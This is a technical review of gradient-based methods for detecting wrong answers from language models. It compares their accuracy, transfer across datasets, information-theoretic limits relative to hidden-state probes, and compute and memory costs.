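The squared gradient norm that Grünefeld and colleagues tested did little better than chance on TriviaQA, with an average AUROC of 0.52, while Grad Detect reached at least 0.81 on the same kind of question. One reason is that a norm discards direction, which can differ consistently between right and wrong answers even when individual gradients are very noisy. In a space with a million dimensions, two random directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.001 in magnitude. If the gradients for wrong answers share a component that makes up a tenth of their length, their similarity to an average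 of many such gradients will be about 0.1, far higher than for random directions. Averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to each question and leaves the shared component. Real gradients are less random than this, since they also share features unrelated to errors, which the classifier has to learn to ignore.

Labels also make it possible to learn whether larger gradients go with wrong answers or right ones, which Grünefeld and colleagues found can differ from one model to another. A classifier can learn the correct direction for each model, whereas using an untrained score requires assuming one.

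A classifier can also learn how much weight to give each layer, whereas the performance of the untrained EPGS score from Liew and colleagues depended heavily on which layer's gradient they used. Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing GRADE's classifier with a threshold on the middle layer's ratio, the last layer's ratio or the average over all layers. All three did clearly worse than the classifier, even though the thresholds were also set using labelled data. The ratios for answerable and unanswerable questions were close in every layer, and the useful information was in how they changed from layer to layer.

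Gradient direction may matter less than having separate features for each layer. In a test with Gemma 3 12B on HaluEval, AURORA's rotation ratios alone gave an accuracy of 97.5%, compared with 98.1% for all features. These ratios depend strongly on gradient size, which suggests that gradient sizes can be very informative when a classifier receives one for each weight matrix and learns how to combine them.

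Training does not fully explain the gap on TriviaQA. ParaGrad, the untrained score from *Gradients with Respect to Semantics Preserving Embeddings Tell the Uncertainty* that uses the gradient of a log-probability, did about as well there as Grad Detect. The experiments on the two methods used different models and ways of judging answers, so they do not show which is better, but they do show that a gradient score can work well on factual questions without a trained classifier.

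### Transfer to other questions, languages and models

AURORA has the most detailed tests of whether a trained detector works on questions unlike those in its training data. The table gives AURORA's balanced accuracy for Llama 3 8B, with one row for each training collection.

| Trained on | HaluEval | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 96.2% | 76.1% | 83.4% | 65.4% |
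| HotpotQA | 56.3% | 96.2% | 96.7% | 63.8% |
| TriviaQA | 58.5% | 94.5% | 98.0% | 64.8% |
| SQuAD | 72.9% | 74.2% | 79.2% | 84.1% |

Detectors trained on either HotpotQA or TriviaQA worked almost as well on the other, but did little better than guessing on HaluEval. Similar questions probably don't explain the transfer, since HotpotQA requires several steps of reasoning and TriviaQA mostly does not. The wrong answers in HotpotQA and TriviaQA may instead share a trait that those in HaluEval lack, such as their style or how they were generated.

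Zhang and colleagues summarise transfer with an average that includes the training collection, which makes transfer look better than it is. For the detector trained on HaluEval, their average is 80.3%, but the average over the three unfamiliar collections is 75.0%. On unfamiliar collections, AURORA still beat HARP in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and training collection. AURORA's largest advantages came after training on HaluEval. HARP did better for Qwen3 8B after training on SQuAD, by 91.1% to 85.8%.

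AURORA also reached 77% to 79% on mathematical reasoning and 68% to 99% on descriptions of images, depending on the model and the type of error. Zhang and colleagues present these as tests on unfamiliar tasks but do not say what data the classifier was trained on.

The version of GRADE that uses the model's answer transferred best between question sets. The version that runs before answering lost much of its accuracy even between Natural Questions and TriviaQA, which both ask for simple facts. A detector that sees only the question may partly learn which questions in a particular collection are hard, which would explain this loss. But when Wang and colleagues reworded questions without changing their meaning, both versions were more stable than the competing methods.

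Hu and colleagues trained EGH on HaluEval and tested it on sentences that GPT-3 had written for encyclopedia-style articles. It performed only slightly worse than when they trained it on sentences from the same collection as the test sentences. The area under the precision-recall curve, a measure similar to AUROC that focuses on the hallucinated cases, was 0.872 instead of 0.898.

Kamat and colleagues trained a separate Grad Detect detector for each of the four question sets and found similar accuracy on all of them. They argue from this that Grad Detect generalises. The results show that the procedure works on different kinds of questions, but not whether a detector trained on one kind works on another.

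The evidence about model families has the same limit. GRADE, Grad Detect and AURORA work with several families, and AURORA also worked on models with 0.8 to 70 billion parameters, but each classifier was trained for the model it was tested on. None of these experiments tested whether a trained classifier transfers to another model, a test that the gradient norm failed in the work by Grünefeld and colleagues. However, EGH and AURORA can use one model's gradients to judge text that another model wrote, as they do on HaluEval.

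None of the four methods has been tested for transfer between languages. *CrossHallu* (2026) compares signs of hallucination in English and Arabic. It calls some of these signs gradient-based, but they are changes in the model's confidence from one token to the next and involve no backward pass.

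## Whether gradients carry error information that activations lack

Kamat and colleagues attribute the success of Grad Detect to information that activations alone do not provide. In a strict sense, gradients cannot provide any such information. With fixed weights and a fixed rule for choosing the target, the gradient is a function of the input, so anyone who has the input and the model can compute it. Information theory calls the resulting limit the data processing inequality:

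I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. X is the input (including the answer, if the detector judges a particular answer), Y is whether the answer is right, and t is any computation on X. A backward pass is one such computation, so the gradient cannot contain more information about Y than X does.

A gradient cannot contain more information than the target and the activations of all layers together, because the backward pass uses only these and the weights, which are the same for every question. The last-layer result of Igoe and colleagues is the simplest case. However, the activations of a single layer may not determine the gradients elsewhere, so a probe that reads one layer can miss information that a gradient contains.

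These limits have little bearing on practical detectors. Hidden-state probes are useful because a small classifier can extract more from activations than from raw text, even though, by the same inequality, activations add no information to the text, and a person who knew enough could judge an answer from the text alone. The practical question is whether gradients make the information even easier to extract.

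### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) make this question precise in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They give the example of an encrypted message, which contains the same information as the plain text in the classical sense because an eavesdropper with unlimited computation could decrypt it. An ordinary reader can learn something only from the plain text. Decryption therefore makes the information usable without adding any in the classical sense.

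Their definition starts from a family V of predictors, such as all logistic regressions on a given set of features. The uncertainty that remains after seeing X is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in the family can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log f[x](y)

Here f[x](y) is the probability that predictor f assigns to the true outcome y after seeing x. Usable information is the improvement over predicting without X:

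I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information and the data processing inequality holds. If V is a smaller family, a computation on X can increase usable information.

A simple case shows how a gradient can make error information easier to use. Suppose an output error e and an activation h are each either 1 or −1, all four combinations are equally common, and the answer is wrong whenever e and h have opposite signs. A logistic regression on e and h can do no better than give every answer a 50% chance of being wrong, so the usable information is zero. The gradient for the weight is the product eh, which is −1 for every wrong answer and 1 for every right one. A logistic regression on eh separates the answers perfectly, so the usable information is one bit. A small neural network could learn to multiply e and h, so it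 would not need the gradient.

The gradient can also lose information. If the answer were instead wrong whenever h was negative, a logistic regression on e and h would predict errors perfectly, but the product eh would be useless.

In a deep network, the gradient at an early layer also depends on the weights of the later layers. A probe on the early layer's activations would have to learn from a few thousand labelled answers how the rest of the network uses them. But the later layers' activations already reflect much of what those weights do, so a probe on them can use that information without a backward pass.

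A gradient also depends on the target answer used to compute it. Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, point out that activations computed before an answer are the same whichever answer follows. If a model has processed only a question about Australia's capital, its activations are the same whether the candidate answer is "Canberra" or "Sydney", but the gradients for the two answers differ. This advantage disappears once the model has processed the answer, because its activations then depend on the answer too.

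To find out what gradients add, one needs a conditional version of usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) both use this idea, which measures what one signal contributes beyond another. For activations A and gradients G, it is

I_V(G → Y | A) = H_V(Y | A) − H_V(Y | A, G)

One can measure what gradients add by training one classifier on activations and another on both activations and gradients, then comparing their log losses on new questions. If the losses were 0.50 and 0.47 bits, the gradients would add 0.03 bits of information about errors. Comparing a gradient detector with an activation detector doesn't measure this gain, because two detectors with the same AUROC may catch the same errors or different ones.

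Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimate's error that typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples and grows with the complexity of the predictor family. A classifier with billions of gradient entries as input could therefore need far more labelled answers than most question sets contain. Researchers have to compress the gradient first, which can discard the useful part.

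### Gradients and activations on other tasks

The argument for using gradients began in work on images. Lee, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* that activations show only what a network has already learned about an input, while gradients show what it would still have to learn. For example, a network trained only on the handwritten digits 0 and 6 should need a larger change to its weights to represent a 1 than one that has also learned straight lines from 7s.

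Their detector, which again uses a target that combines several classes, improved AUROC over the best earlier methods by up to 2.7% on unfamiliar images, 19.8% on adversarial images and 35.6% on corrupted ones. They describe those earlier methods as based on activations. But these are the largest gains, and the detectors differ in more than the signal they use. A feature the network lacks could also show up in its activations as an unusual combination of the features it has. The GradPCA paper compared two methods that were more alike, and the activation version did slightly better.

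To separate the effect of the signal from that of the method, Drechsel and Herbold applied the same method to activations, gradients with respect to activations, and gradients with respect to weights. They studied concepts such as grammatical number, emotion and gender in ten language models. For gender, they took sentences in which the next word was "she" and recorded the signal for "she" and for "he". They averaged the differences over many sentences to get a direction for the concept, then scored each new example by its cosine similarity to that direction.

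Across 15 tasks, Drechsel and Herbold found that activations were best for detecting the concept, while gradients were best for changing the model's behaviour when they added the direction to its activations or weights. The same pattern held when they replaced averaging with a small trained model. This is good evidence that a signal can be useful for changing a model without being the best one for classification. The result may not apply to errors, though, because a false answer need not contain anything that marks it as false, whereas a word such as "she" expresses gender directly.

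One result favours gradients over activations. *On Support Samples of Next Word Prediction* (2025) trained a small classifier on about 1.9 million labelled samples to recognise "support samples", the training samples on which a model's predictions particularly depend. The classifier reached about 80% accuracy with gradients that a random projection had shortened to 4,096 numbers, compared with 65% with the last hidden state and 66% with all hidden states. Giving the hidden-state classifier more parameters did not close the gap.

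This shows that gradients can be much easier to use than activations for some purposes, but this task may suit them unusually well. A training sample affects a model through its gradient, so the gradient should help predict which samples matter. If the target was the actual next word, the gradient also contained information about that word that the preceding hidden state lacked. These advantages may not carry over to detecting wrong answers, because whether an answer is true depends on the outside world.

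### The hidden-state probe in the Grad Detect experiments

Kamat and colleagues make the clearest claim that gradients are better than activations for finding wrong answers. The table shows the AUROCs they report for Qwen2.5 3B on TriviaQA.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Perplexity of the answer | 0.60 |
| Probe on the last layer's hidden states | 0.74 |
| Highest output probability | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.78 |
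| Grad Detect, last five layers | 0.83 |
| Grad Detect, all layers | 0.84 |

Grad Detect outperforms the probe by 0.10, and by 0.09 to 0.14 across all eleven models. But the two methods differ in more than the signal they use, since the probe reads one layer and the full version of Grad Detect combines all of them. The Grad Detect figures are also each model's best result from several configurations, although this should matter little because the configurations had similar accuracy.

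The probe is a weak baseline, with an AUROC 0.02 to 0.06 below that of the highest output probability for every model. The paper's text nevertheless describes the probe as beating all output-level methods by 2 to 6 points. For a single token, the last hidden state determines the output probabilities, so a good probe should at least match a confidence score for that token. The probe's lower AUROC suggests that it had too little data, needed better tuning, or did not see all the tokens that the confidence score used. The table therefore provides no evidence that gradients contain information a good multi-layer probe would miss.

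In the other gradient papers, the gap is smaller or reversed. EPGS beat EigenScore, which uses hidden states, but neither method learns from labels, so the comparison is weak evidence about trained probes. The hidden-state detector HARP slightly outperformed AURORA when both were trained and tested on the same collection. In the EGH experiments on dialogue, adding the gradient to the change in the hidden state raised accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

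### Recent detectors that use activations

Stronger activation baselines now exist. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) surveys several detectors that read every layer. Among them, CLAP compresses each layer's hidden state before classifying the whole sequence, and GHOST tracks the angle and distance between the hidden states of neighbouring layers. Such features would match Grad Detect's layer-by-layer similarities more closely than a probe on one layer does.

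Liang and colleagues also showed how to measure what one signal adds to another. They started with features from the meanings of 20 sampled answers, then added token probabilities, hidden states and finally the separate contributions of attention heads and feed-forward parts. At each stage, the same kind of small classifier predicted whether the model's answer was correct. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. MMLU is the multiple-choice set.

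| Features | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of sampled answers | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 |
| Token probabilities added | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| Hidden states added | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| Separate contributions added | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 |

Hidden states helped noticeably on TriviaQA and PopQA with this model. For the other two models, they raised the AUROC on TriviaQA by only 0.004 and 0.005. The feature set in the last row contains all the information in the previous one, but the PopQA score fell slightly, presumably because the larger set was harder for the classifier to learn from.

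Liang and colleagues split the last hidden state into a part that strongly affects the output scores and a part that affects them only weakly. The second part predicted correctness well by itself, but adding it to the first hardly improved the prediction. A gradient detector with a high AUROC could be redundant in the same way.

Hidden states helped most with confident wrong answers. These are the hardest case for gradient scores that shrink towards zero as the model becomes more confident, which activations do not do. A detector that uses only the gradient's direction avoids part of this problem, but the direction may be hard to measure reliably when the gradient is tiny.

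*CrossHallu* compares three groups of signals with one fixed classifier. The hidden-state features measure how much the hidden states change from one selected layer to the next, the attention features do the same for attention patterns, and the third group summarises the token probabilities. The table gives AUROCs averaged over six models on the English and Arabic versions of TruthfulQA.

| Features | English | Arabic |
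|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.690 | 0.714 |
| Attention | 0.691 | 0.653 |
| Token probabilities | 0.645 | 0.642 |
| All three | 0.719 | 0.745 |

The paper calls hidden states the most informative group of features overall, but on the English questions they did no better than attention. Combining all the features raised the average AUROC by about 0.03 over hidden states alone. The combined detector transferred poorly between languages. When it was trained on English answers, its average AUROC on Arabic answers was 0.626 instead of 0.745, and for two models it was no better than guessing. The experiments did not include a backward pass, so they cannot show whether gradients would add information to these features or transfer better.

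Mixture-of-experts models offer signals that other models lack. Each layer has several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano, 2026) measures how uncertain the router's choice is, how much the chosen experts' outputs differ and how widely the model spreads its use of experts. The paper's detector, InnerExpert, combines these measurements from every layer with features based on hidden states and attention.

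InnerExpert reached AUROCs of up to 0.91 for whole answers and 0.76 for individual tokens in tests on two models and five datasets. Fonseca and colleagues trained it on questions from 2024 and 2025 and also tested it on questions from a later period. For each training question, the model wrote one answer with access to reference evidence and one without, and the answer written without evidence was more likely to be false. This could have made the task easier, because the detector may have learned partly to recognise whether the model had evidence.

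Kamat and colleagues tested Grad Detect only on dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many leading open-weight models now use mixtures of experts, which process each token with only some of the experts. Gradients may behave differently in these models because the unused experts receive no gradient for that token through their outputs.

### Why scores from different papers are not comparable

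InnerExpert's score of 0.91 against Grad Detect's 0.84 does not show that activations are better than gradients, because scores from different papers are not directly comparable. Several papers test semantic entropy on TriviaQA as a baseline, with very different results.

| Experiments | AUROC of semantic entropy on TriviaQA |
|---|---|
| Grünefeld and colleagues, average of four models | 0.55 |
| Liew and colleagues (EPGS), range over models | 0.71–0.77 |
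| Kamat and colleagues (Grad Detect), range over eleven models | 0.74–0.81 |
| The SemGrad experiments, average of three models | 0.80 |

The lowest and highest figures differ by about 0.26, far more than most of the advantages that these papers report for their own methods. The language models differ, and the prompts and sampling methods may too. The rule for marking an answer as wrong also matters, as the EPGS experiments showed. Kamat and colleagues also left out cases where the model declined to answer. Balancing the numbers of right and wrong answers should explain little of the gap, because AUROC does not depend on their proportions.

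Kamat and colleagues and Liang and colleagues both tested the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, but their results are not directly comparable. In Kamat and colleagues' tests, Grad Detect reached 0.86 and a hidden-state probe reached 0.76. Liang and colleagues' features reached 0.908 with hidden states and 0.884 without them. Some of those features came from 20 sampled answers, and the two papers used different labels and training data. The probe's 0.76 looks low by comparison, but the difference does not show that activations beat gradients.

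### What a fair test would require

A fair test would compare gradients and activations from the same layers, using the same answers and labels. If the gradient uses the answer as its target, the activation probe would also have access to the answer. For the down-projection weights that Grad Detect uses, the natural comparison is between the gradient of the weight matrix and the activation entering it.

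The classifiers should have similar capacity but need not be identical. A network suited to 108 similarities may overfit on several thousand activations, so each signal's classifier needs its own tuning within the same limits. The labelled answers used to compute Grad Detect's reference gradients are also training data, so the probe should have access to them too.

The most important comparison is between a classifier that uses activations and one that uses both activations and gradients. Liang and colleagues use a helpful design for this kind of comparison. They train a classifier on one set of features, keep its predictions fixed, and then train a second model to correct them with new features. If gradients add usable information, a second model trained on them should correct errors on questions that neither model saw in training.

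Correlations are a poor substitute for this test. Grünefeld and colleagues found a rank correlation of only about −0.2 between their gradient score and P(True), and took this as confirmation that the two capture largely distinct signals. But a random number would also have little correlation with P(True), and on TriviaQA the gradient score was barely better than guessing. The small improvement on TruthfulQA from combining the gradient score with the aleatoric score is better evidence, although the aleatoric score comes from output probabilities, not hidden states.

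The three trained gradient detectors with a hidden-state comparison meet different parts of this standard.

| Condition | EGH | Grad Detect | AURORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same labelled answers for both signals | yes | yes | yes |
| Same layers | yes | no | no |
| Similar classifiers | yes | no | no |
| Gain from adding gradients to activations | 0.9 points | not measured | not measured |
| Both signals tested on new datasets | no | no | yes |
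| Both signals tested on new models | no | no | no |

EGH comes closest to a fair test of whether gradients add information to activations, but it uses only the last hidden state, where a gradient has the least to add, so its small gain is weak evidence about earlier layers. AURORA has the best evidence on transfer because it usually beat HARP on unfamiliar question collections. However, Liang and colleagues classify HARP as a method that reads a fixed layer, while AURORA reads weight matrices throughout the network and has a very large classifier. Its advantage could come from the extra layers or the larger classifier.

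Transfer to new models is the least tested condition. A probe on raw activations usually cannot move between models, because the same position in two models' hidden states has no shared meaning and the states may differ in length. Gradient norms and similarities can have the same format in every model, so they could in principle transfer, but the gradient norms that Grünefeld and colleagues tested did not. Summaries of activations, such as the angles between neighbouring layers, can also have the same format across models, so a fair test would include them.

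## What it costs to compute gradients while a model is in use

A hidden-state probe reads numbers the model has already computed, while most gradient detectors need a backward pass. Kamat and colleagues estimate that their detector takes twice as much compute as normal inference. Grünefeld and colleagues found that theirs was 46 to 107 times faster than methods that sample more answers. These figures can both be right because the first uses normal inference as its baseline and the second uses methods that generate extra answers.

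### Arithmetic and memory

Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. A forward pass uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition per token, or two operations. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, from How To Scale Your Model, shows that the backward pass takes four. Each layer needs one matrix multiplication to compute the gradient for its own weights and another to pass the error signal to the layer below, and both multiplications are as large as the one in the forward pass.

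Suppose a model has 7 billion weights of two bytes each and gives a 50-token answer to a 200-token question. A forward pass over all 250 tokens takes 2 × 7 billion × 250 = 3.5 trillion operations, and a backward pass takes 7 trillion. These counts leave out attention's comparisons between tokens, which add less than 1% at this length. The gradient has one number per weight, so at two bytes per number it takes up 14 GB, as much as the model itself.

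The backward pass also needs the activations from the forward pass, because a weight's gradient is an error signal multiplied by an activation. Ordinary generation discards most activations and keeps only the KV cache, which stores two vectors per token per layer for use in processing later tokens. How To Scale Your Model estimates that a full backward pass needs about 20 such vectors per token per layer. With 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, that comes to 1.3 GB for 250 tokens. Weights, gradient and activations together need about 29 GB, more than the 24 GB on the graphics card that Liew and colleagues used.

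For a text of 32,000 tokens, the activations alone would need 168 GB. Software can store some of them and recompute the rest during the backward pass, which saves memory but adds computation. The memory used by the gradient is easier to reduce. If a detector uses only one number per layer, it can compute that number when the backward pass reaches the layer and then discard the layer's gradient.

### Why sampling takes longer than its arithmetic suggests

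Sampling ten more answers of 50 tokens each takes 10 × 50 × 14 billion = 7 trillion operations, the same as the backward pass. This assumes that the software processes the question once and reuses its KV cache. If it processes the question again for every answer, the total is 35 trillion.

On a single chip, the backward pass is still much faster than generating the answer. According to an article in ACM Queue, a model can process a whole question in one parallel step but has to generate the answer token by token. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) explains that the chip fetches all the weights from memory again for each new token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that the chip then performs only one or two operations per byte fetched, a small fraction of what it could do. The complete text is available when a backward pass starts,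 so the chip can use each weight it fetches for all 250 tokens.

The table shows the effect for a chip that can read 2 terabytes per second from memory and perform 150 trillion operations per second. Reading 14 GB of weights takes 7 milliseconds, so generating 50 tokens takes 0.35 seconds.

| Step | Operations (trillions) | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the question | 2.8 | 0.02 s |
| Generating the answer | 0.7 | 0.35 s |
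| New forward pass that keeps the activations | 3.5 | 0.02 s |
| Backward pass | 7.0 | 0.05 s |
| Ten more answers, one after another | 7.0 | 3.5 s |
| Ten more answers, generated together | 7.0 | about 0.35 s |

A gradient check, which consists of a new forward pass and a backward pass, takes 0.07 seconds. This is 50 times faster than sampling ten answers one after another, but only five times faster than sampling them in parallel, because parallel sampling uses each weight fetched from memory for all ten answers.

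The comparison changes again on a busy server that generates answers for many users in one batch. Above a certain batch size, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck for the multiplications with weights, as *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains. On the chip assumed here, this happens at about 75 answers. The number of operations then matters more than memory traffic, and the gradient check needs 10.5 trillion, three times as many as the original answer and 50% more than ten further samples. Sampling still has a disadvantage, because the chip has to reread each answer's KV cache for every token, however large the batch.

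### Making the gradient cheaper

A detector rarely needs the gradient for every weight. The table gives estimates, for the same example, of the backward-pass compute for options that need less compute. All of these options also need the forward pass.

| Gradient | Operations (trillions) | Size of the result |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 7.0 | 14 GB |
| Last five of 32 blocks | 1.1 | 2.2 GB |
| Last block | 0.2 | 0.4 GB |
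| One hidden state, halfway up | 1.8 | 8 kB |
| Low-rank adapters in every layer | about 3.5 | about 80 MB |
| Norm of each layer, from inner products | 3.9 | one number per layer |

The cheapest choice is the output layer, whose gradient norm needs no backward pass, as the case of GradNorm showed.

Computing gradients for only the last few blocks saves nearly all the backward computation in earlier blocks, because the backward pass can stop early. The savings are much smaller for the first few blocks, because the error signal still has to pass through every later layer, which takes half the arithmetic of a full backward pass. Grad Detect uses one weight matrix per layer, so its savings are limited for the same reason. If that matrix holds a quarter of the weights, as in a typical layout, the backward pass takes 4.4 trillion operations instead of 7 trillion.

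Grad Detect also needs memory to store three averages, which it compares with each gradient. For the example model, each average would take up 3.5 GB, or 10.5 GB in total. Using only the last five blocks would reduce the total to 1.6 GB.

EPGS uses only the last block but computes two gradients, one with noise in the question and one without. In the example, its two forward passes take 7 trillion operations and its two short backward passes take about 0.4 trillion. A detector that compared the activations with and without noise would need almost as much compute, because it would run the same two forward passes.

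Computing a gradient with respect to a hidden state, as SemGrad does, only requires backpropagating to that state, without computing gradients for any layer's weights. The result is a vector of 4,096 numbers instead of 7 billion.

Low-rank adapters, which AURORA uses, also avoid most of the computation for weight gradients. For a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the two small matrices of a rank-16 adapter have 131,072 gradient values in total, compared with 16.8 million for the full matrix. But the error signal must still pass backward through every layer with an adapter.

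Random projection mainly saves storage. Shortening a gradient to 4,096 numbers reduces it from 14 GB to 8 kB, but the model must compute the full gradient first. Multiplying that gradient by an ordinary random matrix would then take 57 trillion operations, eight times as many as the backward pass. It takes less computation to shorten each error signal e and activation h separately, using random matrices A and B, and then multiply the shortened vectors. Because (Ae)(Bh)ᵀ equals A(ehᵀ)Bᵀ, this gives a projection of the gradient ehᵀ without computing the full gradient.

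### Computing a norm without the gradient

The same structure lets the norm of a layer's gradient be computed without forming the gradient. Goodfellow (2015) showed this in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* for a layer that processes one vector per example. For such a layer, the squared norm is the squared length of the error signal times the squared length of the activation vector. If the layer has p inputs and p outputs, the extra work grows with p instead of p².

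A language model adds up one such product for every token, so the formula also needs the inner products between tokens:

‖G‖² = Σₜ Σᵤ (eₜ · eᵤ)(hₜ · hᵤ)

Here G is the layer's gradient, and eₜ and hₜ are the error signal and activation vector for token t. Suppose there are two tokens, with e₁ = (1, 0), h₁ = (1, 2), e₂ = (1, 1) and h₂ = (2, 0). Adding the outer products of eₜ and hₜ gives a G with rows (3, 2) and (2, 0), whose squared norm is 9 + 4 + 4 = 17. Multiplying the inner products of the error signals by those of the activations gives 1 × 5 for the first token, 2 × 4 for the second, and 1 × 2 for each of the two cross terms, which also add up to 17.

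This method saves memory and arithmetic only on shorter texts, because the number of token pairs grows with the square of the text's length. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) gives the condition for saving memory as 2T² < d₁d₂, where T is the number of tokens and d₁ and d₂ are the matrix's dimensions. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the limit is about 2,900 tokens. By the formulas in *Differentially Private Optimization on Large Model at Small Cost* (2022), the method also needs less arithmetic than forming the gradient for texts of up to 2,048 tokens, and about an eighth as much at 250 tokens. For longer texts, such as the reasoning that many current models write before they answer, forming the gradient one layer at a time needs less memory and arithmetic.

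The method has two other limits. First, adding up the layers' squared norms assumes each layer has its own weights, a condition that *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) discusses. Some models use one matrix to read tokens in and to score tokens at the output. If the two uses gave gradients of (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the true gradient would be zero, but the separate squared norms would add up to 2. Second, the method works only for squared norms and for dot products between gradients. The sum of absolute values, which worked best for GradNorm, has no such shortcut when a text has several tokens.

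The cosine similarity in EPGS requires only dot products, so the inner-product method could compute the whole score without forming either gradient. This would save little because EPGS uses only one block.

### Measured costs

The published timings use different models, chips and starting points.

| Detector | Model | Added time per question | Comparison in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad Detect, all layers | Qwen2.5 3B | 47 ms | 45 ms for one forward pass |
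| Grad Detect, last five layers | Qwen2.5 3B | 23 ms | 45 ms for one forward pass |
| Squared gradient norm | Four models | 60–150 ms | 5.2–11.3 s for semantic entropy |

Kamat and colleagues report that Grad Detect adds 47 milliseconds to inference, with 38 for the backward pass, 3 for the similarities and 6 for the classifier. Together with the 45-millisecond forward pass, the total is 92 milliseconds, or 2.0 times normal inference. Using only the last five layers reduces the total to 68 milliseconds, or 1.5 times. Those layers are about a seventh of the model, but using them still adds almost half as much time as the full method, so some of the overhead does not shrink with the number of layers.

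The reported times for sampling are 225 milliseconds for five answers and 450 for ten, exactly five and ten times the time for one forward pass. But an answer takes roughly one forward pass per token, so these figures leave out most of the generation. Full sampling would take much longer, so Grad Detect's speed advantage is larger than these figures indicate. Its overhead relative to normal use is also smaller than the factor of two suggests. If a 50-token answer took 20 milliseconds per token, generating it would take a second, and Grad Detect would add less than 5%.

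The same paper also reports that processing 1,000 questions with a model of 3 billion weights took two to four hours on one A100, the type of chip used for the other timings. That is 7 to 14 seconds per question, at least 78 times the reported 92 milliseconds. The longer time includes gradients for both fixed replies, which would explain only a factor of about two. The 92 milliseconds may therefore be for an optimised version, or exclude work such as storing the gradients.

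Grünefeld and colleagues timed their score on TruthfulQA with a faster chip, an H100. They excluded the time to generate the original answer, which every method needs. For Llama 3.2 3B, the gradient norm took 0.08 seconds and semantic entropy took 8.94 seconds. If generating one answer takes about a tenth as long as sampling ten, including it would bring the totals to roughly 0.9 and 9.8 seconds, making the gradient method about 11 times faster instead of more than 100.

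They count one backward pass and no extra forward pass. Ordinary generation does not keep the activations a backward pass needs, so a deployed system would usually need the extra forward pass too. If their times leave it out, including it would raise them by about half and hardly change the comparison. Batching the samples would change it more. For Llama 3.2 3B, P(True) with five samples took 5.37 seconds and an entropy measure with ten took 8.18 seconds, so the samples probably did not run fully in parallel.

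On TriviaQA with Llama-2-7B, Liew and colleagues measured 263 seconds for EPGS, 123 seconds for methods that need only forward passes, and 2,847 seconds for EigenScore and a similar method. These are totals for a set of questions, so only the ratios are informative. EPGS took about twice as long as the forward-only methods, which include semantic entropy. But the 123 seconds probably leave out some of semantic entropy's work, because it has to sample several answers and compare their meanings, yet its reported time is the same as that of a simpler entropy score.

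Peak memory was 15.6 GB for EPGS and 13.95 GB for the forward-only methods. Two gradients for one block would account for about half the difference. This confirms that restricting the gradient to the last block makes the method practical on a single consumer graphics card.

The running time of EPGS grew less with longer answers than that of the forward-only methods. For Llama-3-8B, it rose by 27% from TriviaQA to TruthfulQA, while theirs rose by 91%. This is probably because EPGS processes the extra tokens in parallel, whereas generation handles them one at a time. Liew and colleagues instead attribute the difference to using only the tokens of the key entity in the loss, but the forward passes still have to process the whole answer.

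Hidden-state probes require less computation than any of these methods. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) measured a probe on Qwen3-14B that added 0.0126 seconds, or about 2%, to the 0.64 seconds needed to generate an answer. The test processed 256 questions at a time, so these times are averages under heavy batching, where a gradient detector would be at its greatest disadvantage.

### Indexing the training data

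Tracing an answer to the training examples that influenced it requires gradients for the examples as well as for the answer. Searching all the training data is practical only if most of this computation happens in advance.

Computing a gradient for every training example takes a forward and a backward pass over the data, six operations per weight per token. Indexing the full training data therefore takes about as much arithmetic as training on it once. Storing the full gradients would be impossible in practice. For the 365 million passages that Chang and colleagues searched with a model of 8 billion weights, they would take up 5.8 million terabytes at two bytes per number. Shortening each gradient to 4,096 numbers would reduce this to 3 terabytes.

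With such an index, each query requires one gradient and 365 million short dot products. The dot products take about 3 trillion operations, less than the backward pass in the 7-billion-weight example. Reading the 3-terabyte index from storage may take longer than the arithmetic. The index is specific to one set of weights, so further training makes it out of date. TracIn compares gradients at several checkpoints, which multiplies the computation needed for indexing by the number of checkpoints.

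The alternative is to choose candidates by text search and compute their gradients only when a query arrives. This avoids the index but makes each query slower. On the chip assumed earlier, computing gradients for 10,000 candidates of 250 tokens each would take about 12 minutes. Twenty candidates, the number Xia and colleagues used for each answer, would take 1.4 seconds.

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* uses the inner-product method to compute dot products during training, which avoids storing gradients. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) adapts the approach to Adam, a widely used optimiser. But the approach can only trace the sources of examples that are available during training, so it cannot explain an unexpected answer later.

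### Requirements for deployment

All these methods need access to the model's weights. A company can run them on its own model, and anyone can run them on a model with downloadable weights, but a customer who receives only text through an online service cannot. Kamat and colleagues suggest training a detector that needs less compute to imitate the gradient-based one, as other researchers have trained hidden-state probes to imitate semantic entropy. If the new detector worked equally well using only activations, the backward pass would be unnecessary at inference.

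Software that serves models to users is built around forward passes and the KV cache. The simplest way to add a gradient check is to send the finished text to a second copy of the model, which doubles the memory needed for weights unless the two processes can share them.

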